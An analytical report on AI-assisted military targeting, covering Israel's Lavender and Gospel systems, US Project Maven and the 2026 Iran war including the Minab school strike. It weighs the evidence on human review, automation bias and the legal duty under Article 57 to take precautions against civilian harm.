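The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Its account falls between Abraham's and the army's. Some of the people it interviewed may have been among Abraham's six sources, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

Three people said that before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. For Lavender's predictions, the rule required two pieces of intelligence produced by people. Two people said that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. Vetting a nomination from Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. But a soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all, and another person said that at times the only requirement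 was that the target was male.

The Post also found that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misinterpreted slang. A commander who does not know that a finding came from that software has no reason to ask about its weaknesses.

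The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

Kahn and colleagues rely on the Post's report in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They conclude that the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide "was likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

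The first half of that conclusion is too strong. A range of three minutes to five hours is good evidence that not every check took 20 seconds, but the same report says that some soldiers checked only the target's sex and others checked nothing, which supports B.'s account for at least some targets and periods. The second half is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the first. If commanders had decided that a Lavender rating and a male voice were enough for a junior suspect, a 20-second check did what their policy required.

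### What has come out since

An Associated Press investigation of February 2025, published by Fortune (2025), drew on internal documents and interviews with Israeli officials and company employees. It found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after the October 2023 attack, and that faulty data or flawed algorithms could lead to wrong targets. This supports the Post's account of unreliable language software. In September 2025 Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to its Azure cloud service after The Guardian reported that the unit used phone calls collected through mass surveillance to identify bombing targets. Microsoft was enforcing its terms of service, and its decision did not establish that any strike was unlawful.

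In 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained internal documents about another system, Server in the Sky. It runs on drones, detects and classifies targets in their video, and determines whether to pass the information to commanders or troops. Haaretz reported that the army used it extensively in Gaza. This makes drone video less clearly an independent second source. The camera collects new information, but if software has already labelled the man in the picture, the officer may be checking one system's classification against another's.

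Courts have so far added little to the record. South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague raises the question of whether software made crucial bombing decisions. But genocide requires intent to destroy a group, and the court could rule on that intent without establishing whether analysts took feasible precautions. Bo found that, as of 2025, no war crimes prosecution over Gaza or any other conflict had involved an AI-enabled targeting system.

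### Four legal readings

Lawyers who write about these systems have mostly had to work from press reports. Wolf uses the +972 account only as an illustration and does not assume that it is accurate. Andersin notes that the reports are hard to verify, but considers them impossible to ignore given the scale of civilian harm in Gaza.

The method that Michael Schmitt developed with Schauss would not rule out Lavender merely because it produces probabilities, and 90 per cent certainty could be enough for some targets. But the method requires more certainty for less important targets, so it is less favourable to the army in the +972 account than it first appears. On the scale used earlier, where a low-level fighter with a value of 0.25 required 80 per cent certainty, a target with a value of 0.1 would require 91 per cent. One officer called the junior suspects "garbage targets". If their value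 was as low as 0.1, 90 per cent might not have been enough, even before the army lowered the threshold.

Dorsey and Bo are more critical of the systems themselves. They argue that speed, scale, error and cognitive bias can together lead to violations, particularly of the duty to take precautions. Their argument depends on Lavender and Gospel influencing which people and buildings analysts look at, not on whether checks lasted only 20 seconds. The IDF acknowledges in its own description of Gospel that the system has this influence for buildings.

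Gal Dahan and Mimran, the former legal adviser, have written about the Israeli systems, and Andersin cites them on another tool, Fire Factory, which analyses data on previous targets and helps set priorities and allocate targets. The systems perform different tasks, so an error in one may breach a different duty from an error in another. A mistake by Lavender concerns verification, while a poor schedule from Fire Factory could mean attacking when more civilians are present. Mimran told the Post that Western armies must adopt AI to compete with rivals such as China, and called it a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

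Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four tools: Gospel, Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and a system that used mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. It found that all four relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In its 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch says that this creates conditions in which Israeli forces "may violate" the law. This claim about risk would stand even if every analyst had spent an hour on each name, because analysts can still reach a wrong answer from bad data. It would be weaker if, as the IDF says, analysts always consulted other sources.

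The table shows which legal conclusions depend on which disputed facts.

| Question of fact | Reported account | IDF's position | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Lavender rate people? | Abraham and the Post: yes, by likelihood of membership | It is a database that links existing intelligence | Whether thresholds and error rates are relevant to its use |
| Did someone check each nomination independently? | Abraham: for junior suspects, only the target's sex. The Post: often one human source, sometimes none | An analyst examines every target | Whether Israel breached the duty to verify |
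| Did commanders weigh civilian harm for each strike? | Abraham: fixed allowances for junior suspects | Yes, for each specific strike | Whether anyone assessed proportionality |
| Did officers confirm that the target was still there? | Abraham: sometimes not, even after several hours | Procedures require feasible precautions | Whether Israel breached the duty to update its information |

The answers can differ from strike to strike. Careful planning of an attack on a tunnel is not evidence of care in a night raid on the home of a junior suspect. Even if the +972 account is entirely true, it would not by itself make every strike unlawful. The UN special rapporteur Ben Saul said that if the reports were accurate, many Israeli strikes would be war crimes because they were disproportionate.

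Criticism of the army's timing and method of attack depends less on the disputed facts. If "Where's Daddy?" can detect when a man enters his home, similar tracking could in principle detect when he leaves it. Several sources said the army routinely chose to attack men in homes where no military activity was taking place, because the men were easier to find there. If the army could feasibly have struck the same man elsewhere, its choice of timing and method would have breached the duty to minimise civilian harm, even if Lavender had identified him correctly and the expected harm was not excessive.

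### Deference, policy or volume?

If many checks were as cursory as the officers say, reviewers may have trusted the machine too much, commanders may have set low standards, or the demand for targets may have left too little time for review. These explanations overlap, but each implies that something different would have changed the outcome.

If deference was the main cause, reviewers with enough time and freedom to reject names would still have approved wrong ones. Some evidence supports this. B. said that checks became shorter once staff saw that Lavender was usually right, which matches the experiments on reliable automation. He also said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, but he could be right to trust it more than a grieving colleague. The officers knew of the 10 per cent error rate and carried on because their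 superiors had accepted it. That is not necessarily automation bias, because a person can follow an order to rely on a machine without overestimating its accuracy.

Deference to machines also cannot explain the decisions of senior commanders who, according to the Post, didn't know which findings came from algorithms. They may have trusted the reports too much, but they could have done the same with reports written entirely by people.

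The evidence for command policy is stronger, because behaviour changed when the orders did, and these changes did not require reviewers to trust Lavender any more or less. Before the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such attacks, and only then needed software to find tens of thousands of junior members. B. said attacks became very difficult when the civilian allowance fell to five, because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family inside. The army later stopped generating junior targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure and, according to one officer, to save bombs.

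There is also good evidence of pressure to produce more targets. B. said that superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more. Another officer added about 1,200 names to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, though he had no particular new reason to suspect those people.

It is less clear that the volume of names made thorough checks impossible. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If each spent eight hours a day on review, that would total 2,400 hours a day. An hour for each of 37,000 names would have taken about 15 days, and five hours each about 77 days. These figures are optimistic, since the soldiers had other duties and also reviewed Gospel's nominations. But they suggest that an hour per name was feasible over a campaign of several months, if commanders had been willing to strike more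 slowly. Much of the time pressure therefore came from policy.

This evidence has its own bias. Officers who regret what they did have a reason to stress their orders, which shift responsibility to their superiors. The IDF has a reason to stress its rules instead, which require careful review by an analyst at every step. Approval logs could help distinguish between the explanations by showing how long reviewers spent on each name, how many they rejected, and whether rejections fell when the quotas rose. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the Israeli military detailed questions about its digital tools on 13 May 2024. It had received no answer when it published its findings that September.

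## What do American operations show, from 1988 to the war with Iran?

American forces relied on software to identify targets decades before current AI systems, and the government has published at least parts of its inquiries into several mistakes. The older inquiries are more informative than anything officials have released about Gaza or Iran, because investigators could compare the data the equipment recorded with what crews did.

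### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system.

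The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system supplied data from which the crew could have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner. The recordings show it climbing steadily and transmitting only a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield. Fogarty found that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

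The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The large screens in front of him did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display. Expecting an attack, the crew misread data that was hard to read, rather than considering the machine's advice and rejecting it.

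### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. The classification criteria were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. The crew had trained to recognise threats in general, but not to spot false alarms.

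In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after a Patriot system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the system was meant to stop, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. On those figures, the batteries mistakenly fired on about 0.005 per cent of flights, but two of the eleven objects they fired on, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft.

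This is the best-documented American case of people acting on a wrong machine classification. Automation bias probably explains only part of it, because a crew with one minute, no identification signal and poor communications had almost no way to tell that the software was wrong.

### A white Toyota in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone struck a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had intelligence that an attacker would use such a car. They followed Ahmadi for about eight hours and mistook his errands for preparations for an attack and the water containers he loaded for explosives.

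The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the mistake to errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the strike, though he said this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation.

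Said's public findings did not blame targeting software. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security, sees a "very real possibility" that an algorithm matched the loading of the car to a pattern from earlier car bombings and nominated the car as a target. But it concedes that outsiders cannot know how the military selected the target, and Said's full report is classified. The Kabul strike is therefore poor evidence about AI, but better evidence about reviewers. Eight hours of video did not help the analysts because they fitted each new observation to the first report, much as the drone crew had done in Uruzgan in 2010.

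### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to get software that could search drone video analysts had no time to watch. Google, the first main technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data company Palantir took over much of the work. The project has produced computer vision algorithms, which detect objects in images and video, and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines drone, radar, satellite and text data on one screen.

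In the war with Iran, the platform collected information on enemy positions, identified the American unit best placed to strike each target and proposed attack routes and munitions, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the platform can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. It therefore supports most of the targeting cycle, from target development to mission planning.

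In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September. Many of them presumably use it for work other than approving strikes.

#### How accurate is it?

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its score fell to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times gives the 60 and 84 per cent figures as accuracy for objects in general, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. It is safer to apply the figures only to tanks, because accuracy with tanks establishes little about accuracy with trucks, people or buildings.

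Even for tanks, the scores don't show how often the software marks other objects, such as buses, as tanks. The scores also predate the war with Iran by at least two years, and the Pentagon had good reason to improve the algorithms in that time.

#### Twenty people instead of 2,000

In Maven's best-known result, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people before 2026 and performed comparably to the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues take this comparison from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University.

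The comparison covers only speed and output. It would be much more reassuring if it included a count of mistakes, particularly of civilian sites that each staff failed to recognise. If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each target gets a hundredth of the human time. That may be harmless where the software replaces copying coordinates between programs, which used to take up much of the day. It is more dangerous if some of the other 1,980 people used to check whether a building was still a barracks.

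#### The language models

Maven now also includes large language models. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents, and a person familiar with its use told The Independent that it helps staff get through intelligence reports but does not decide what to strike. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The most important difference between the accounts is whether Claude proposes targets, because a model that does so determines which files analysts open, in addition to the risk that its summaries mislead them.

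The Pentagon has since changed suppliers. After a dispute over safeguards in early 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. It has also used a government version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Maven before the war with Iran

American forces were using Maven in strikes years before the public knew of it. In 2019 special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were agricultural labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

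If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people judged it to be hostile. But without the detection, the helicopters might not have fired on it. The correct output led to an attack on civilians because nobody established who they were.

The case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, is harder to interpret. In February 2024, American aircraft struck dozens of sites in Iraq and Syria after a militia drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan. A Central Command official told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets. The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, investigated al-Rawi's death and found that he was the first known civilian killed in a series of strikes that the United States had acknowledged carrying out with the help of AI.

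That acknowledgement covers the series as a whole, so it does not establish that software nominated the site where al-Rawi died. He may also have been near a site that the software had classified correctly, in which case any mistake was in the estimate of civilian harm or the choice of weapon.

Somalia allows something closer to a statistical comparison, because Airwars has records of alleged American strikes there from before and after Maven's algorithms arrived at an American base in the country in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two.

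| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for some 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, is small enough to be due to chance. President Trump had also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, which removed the requirement of near certainty there. According to the investigation itself, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon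 rarely discloses which strikes used it.

These figures therefore do not show that Maven caused any deaths, but they weigh against the claim that it made strikes safer. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for that claim. Even a system that reduced the harm from each strike could increase the total harm if it let commanders find and attack many more targets.

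### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours their forces had used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, puts American strikes at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of them.

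The most formal statement is a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in a lawsuit against xAI in June 2026. The officer said that Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The declaration is good evidence that a language model was part of the process, but it does not show whether Grok proposed targets, summarised reports or did something more routine. It may also overstate Grok's contribution, because it was a statement about the product's value.

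Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Critics doubt that people have enough time to make that decision properly. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check that they are attacking legitimate military targets. According to Just Security, the first day's total was ten times what staffs could process before Maven.

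These numbers don't show how long reviewers spent on each target, because much of the checking may have happened before the war. Former officials told Albergotti that Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. They said reviewers would look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 900 of the 1,000 targets came from that list, a one-hour final check of each would take 900 hours, which 38 analysts could complete by working two 12-hour shifts each. A force of Central Command's size could easily provide that many analysts.

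No official has published how many targets were prepared before the war or how many people checked them. Indirect evidence suggests that the prepared list was important. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington by July that the designated targets in Iran had been "mostly exhausted", which implies that the staff could not produce good new targets at will.

Entries on a long target list can go out of date before an attack. If one in 200 of 1,000 old entries had changed use since an analyst last looked, a force that attacked them all in a day would hit five wrong buildings unless a final check caught the changes. Preparing targets in advance reduces the time pressure on reviewers, but it makes the final check more necessary.

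### The school in Minab

The first day's targets included a block in the southern Iranian city of Minab that contained buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls. American missiles hit the school. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. In a July letter to the Pentagon, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators cited at least 175 deaths and wrote that, if confirmed, this would be the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

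The school was on an American target list, and evidence that it was a school had been available for years. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that it had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst also flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note did not reach the people who needed it, partly because their computer systems did not communicate with each other. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets also contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They said that the military had ignored these warnings for "expediency" and that this had directly contributed to the strike, as The New Arab recounts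 in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

In March a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for the attack on the school and traced it to outdated targeting data, according to The New York Times. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT attributed the delay that followed to failures that went back years and needed more examination. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in early July the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

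The reported facts make a strong case that the United States breached its duty to verify the target, whatever part software played. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (March 2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The later reports of ignored warnings strengthen that argument considerably. The target was a fixed building, and the check that the platform prompted would have needed little more than a recent photograph. If the attackers skipped it for "expediency", the time pressure was largely self-imposed, because they had chosen the date.

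### Has any inquiry tied Minab to AI?

No published inquiry has done so. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to have caused the mistake, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list and had missed both the changes in satellite images and public information about the school. But by September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review had described a series of preventable failures to Bloomberg, including overreliance on Palantir's AI technology, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026).

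Albergotti's sources were former officials and people who knew parts of the campaign, speaking less than three weeks after the strike. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the review, so their account deserves more weight. But they are anonymous, and "overreliance" could mean several things. Staff may have assumed an entry was current because it was on the platform. They may have expected the software to alert them if anything was wrong. Or commanders may have cut the number of human reviewers because they thought Maven had made them unnecessary.

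The reports of ignored warnings complicate matters further, because the same attack could have involved two different mistakes. A commander who bypassed an alert about old data relied on the software too little, at least in that respect, and made a mistake similar to the one on the Vincennes. An analyst who accepted the entry without looking at the site would have made a mistake more like that of the Patriot crews.

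It is also unclear whether reviewers used the software available to them. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers who noticed something odd in the final review would commonly have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but the experts did not know whether anyone had done so. Without older images to compare, a reviewer had little reason to doubt the label on the file.

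In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) argues against blaming software at all. The paper usefully compares Minab with the Kabul strike and with the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. According to the military's own investigation, the aircraft's targeting system in Kunduz first directed the crew to an empty field. The crew then chose a nearby building that matched a verbal description. When the system later pointed to the correct building, they continued to rely on the description and attacked the hospital.

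American forces therefore attacked protected buildings by mistake well before they had Maven, and removing it would not update a target database. But Crootof's argument does not excuse the software's users. The Pentagon decided how quickly to strike, which warnings commanders could bypass and how many people would check a list. If it made those decisions because it trusted Maven to prevent mistakes, the overreliance was institutional, even if no individual officer especially trusted the software.

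### Who checks the results?

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. Lewis thinks whether someone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

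In 2022, partly in response to the Kabul strike, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm that included the civilian protection centre. Turse reported that the centre lost most of its staff before the war with Iran began. The cuts did not necessarily cause the Minab strike, since the analyst's 2019 warning went astray before Austin's plan existed, but they left fewer people to check whether the other 13,000 strikes had included similar mistakes. The Minab strike became known because so many children died and reporters pursued it. If a wrong entry had led to a strike on an empty house, that strike would probably still be counted as a target hit.

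Members of Congress have sought information about both the strike and the military's use of AI. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March how far the military had used AI in Iran, and the senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation in their letter of 13 July. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Senators have also introduced several bills on military AI.

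## Could AI advice improve precautions?

Information that could have stopped the strikes on the school in Minab and the car in Kabul existed before the missiles hit, but the people deciding did not find or notice it. The case for AI advice is that software could bring such information to their attention in time.

### How attackers come to hit civilians

Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, has studied about 2,000 incidents with colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation that works for the armed forces. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) report in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that the US military in Afghanistan used to assume that civilians died because they were near a valid target. In about half of the incidents, however, the target itself turned out to be civilian, and a more precise bomb does not help someone whom the crew has mistaken for a fighter.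 The measures that forces introduced between 2006 and 2008 rested on the wrong assumption, and the number of incidents kept rising.

When civilians died near a valid target, the attackers had usually not expected it. Some of the dead had been indoors, and others had entered the area after staff estimated the likely harm. Drone operators also tend to zoom in just before firing, so they can miss a person or car approaching from the side. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, calls this the soda-straw problem and traces it to a 1999 attack on a Serbian railway bridge. The NATO pilot, using a five-inch screen, did not see a passenger train in time, and at least ten people were killed or went missing.

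CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm and finds at least one of them in every incident. This supports the case that AI advice could improve precautions, because software handles specific, recurring problems best.

### What the software would do

The table shows four functions that Lewis and Ilachinski propose, with a limitation of each.

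| Mistake | Proposed function | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The crew zooms in and misses people arriving | Watch the wider area and send an alert | It cannot see people indoors |
| The estimate of civilian harm is out of date | Compare the images behind the estimate with newer ones | It needs a recent image |
| The crew loses a suspect's car and follows another | Detect that the tracked vehicle has changed | The first car may also have been civilian |
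| The crew overlooks a red cross or red crescent | Search the image for protected emblems | Many protected sites have no emblem |

Emblem recognition is the closest of these to practical use, since the Australian armed forces have tested it in the field. Crews can miss an emblem because they are concentrating on a threat, or because an infrared camera makes colours hard to distinguish. An emblem is a good reason to look again, although it does not prove that a site is still protected, because fighters may be misusing it.

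According to Just Security, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise emblems or aid workers. Developers train these systems mainly on threats, and aid agencies can resemble armed forces in the data because they drive armoured vehicles in convoys, store supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. The article proposes a pass-or-fail test, which a system would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. This could protect marked clinics and ambulances, but schools do not normally carry such emblems.

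Some software already searches for unmarked sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties* describes a Palantir tool that checks the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always checks the American no-strike list, which can be out of date, and can also use other sources, such as social media or reports from aid groups. Users decide how far from the target to search, which additional sources to include and how often to repeat the check, so a careless user can still miss a school.

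Even a simple database can help. Margulies notes that the aircraft that attacked the Kunduz hospital in 2015 had taken off in a hurry, without loading an electronic no-strike list that included the hospital's coordinates.

Software can also help commanders choose a weapon, time or target. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes American programs that simulate a weapon's effects many times and estimate how many civilians are in an area. When several targets are equally useful, Article 57(3) requires a commander to choose the one whose attack would endanger civilians least, and similar tools could help identify it. Vestner also suggests that armies may come to express feasibility in numbers. For example, they might reject a burdensome precaution if its chance of preventing civilian harm were below 20 per cent. Such a cut-off would be hard to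 defend for quick checks, because a five-minute look at a new photograph could be worthwhile even if it saved a family only one time in 50.

#### Why warnings can tolerate more errors than nominations

A false warning usually wastes a few minutes, but wrongly nominating a target can kill someone. Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes, and 20 of them would hit civilians whose presence should stop the attack. An alert system flags 16 of those 20, along with 98 of the other 980. About 86 per cent of its 114 alerts are false, which would be disastrous for a list of targets. But if each alert takes ten minutes to check, the army can check them all in 19 hours.

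The greater danger is that crews treat the absence of an alert as proof that no civilians are present. Suppose crews without the software would notice the civilians in 10 of the 20 cases. The next table shows how many cases they would catch with it, assuming that crews who keep looking catch half of the cases the software misses.

| Share of cases the software detects | Crews keep looking | Crews rely on the alerts |
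|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 40% | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The software helps in three of the four situations. In the fourth, it performs poorly and crews have stopped checking for themselves, so they catch fewer cases than they would without it.

In its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC accepts that well-designed systems could help commanders assess all available information. It also says that users must be able to compare the output with another source and have time to deliberate. Slowing down can save lives. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who suspected that two people digging in a road were planting a bomb. The crew had time to look from another angle and saw that they were children. Software that saves an hour of analysis makes this kind of check easier, provided the commander doesn't use the hour for another attack.

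### Could a commander be obliged to use AI advice?

The argument for a duty to use AI advice rests on the word "feasible" in Article 57. Suppose a headquarters has a tool that reliably finds civilians its staff miss, and a check takes one minute. The check is feasible, so a commander who skips it without a good reason has arguably breached the duty to take precautions.

Margulies defends a related duty but places it mainly on the state. On his reading, "constant care" applies at every level and at all times, so a state must make systematic efforts to give its planners better technology, including high-resolution video and AI. An individual planner is not responsible for equipment the state did not supply. Relying on blurred video when nothing better is available breaches the law only if a reasonable commander would have found it too vague to tell fighters from civilians. The state's duty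 is one of good faith, which Margulies calls a relaxed standard that varies with a country's resources.

An army would not break the law merely by having no AI, just as states need not buy the most precise weapons. The case for a duty to use AI is much stronger when the tool is already installed and costs almost nothing to run, but even then it depends on three conditions.

The first is availability. A software licence is of little use to a unit unless the unit also has a data connection, recent images and someone trained to interpret the results.

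The tool must also be reliable where the army uses it. Maven's score for recognising tanks fell by half in snow, and a detector tested on quiet roads may do badly in a city full of displaced families. Human Rights Watch argues that formal methods and simulations can only partially assess AI systems.

Finally, there must be a fair comparison between people using the tool and people working without it. Both groups need the same images and the same amount of time, or any improvement may come from better images or extra time. The comparison should also include the software working alone, to show whether people improve on its output or make it worse.

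If all three conditions hold, the commander would have to consult the tool and take its output seriously, but would not have to follow it. The duty would cover only functions that help to verify targets or spare civilians. Article 57 does not oblige an army to use software that finds more people to attack, even if the same product also warns about schools.

### Do people and machines do better together?

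*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose from fixed options, as a reviewer of target nominations does. These results don't support the claim, often made by defenders of AI advice, that a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

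The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, using two tasks from one study as examples, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

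| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A rough calculation shows that, with the reviews, participants did not choose well enough between their own answers and the AI's. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, only one of them would have been right in about 48 per cent of cases. Participants would have had to choose the right answer in 69 per cent of those cases to match the AI, but the combined score implies that they did so in about 60 per cent. With the birds, only one of them would have been right in about 36 per cent of cases, and participants chose correctly in about 86 per cent of those.

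A person and a machine, like two human reviewers, gain less from working together if they make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) includes this effect in a formal model, along with how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

Later work has qualified these findings without overturning them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. It also cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which people with AI did not beat the AI alone, even on examples unlike those in its training data, where one might expect human judgement to help most.

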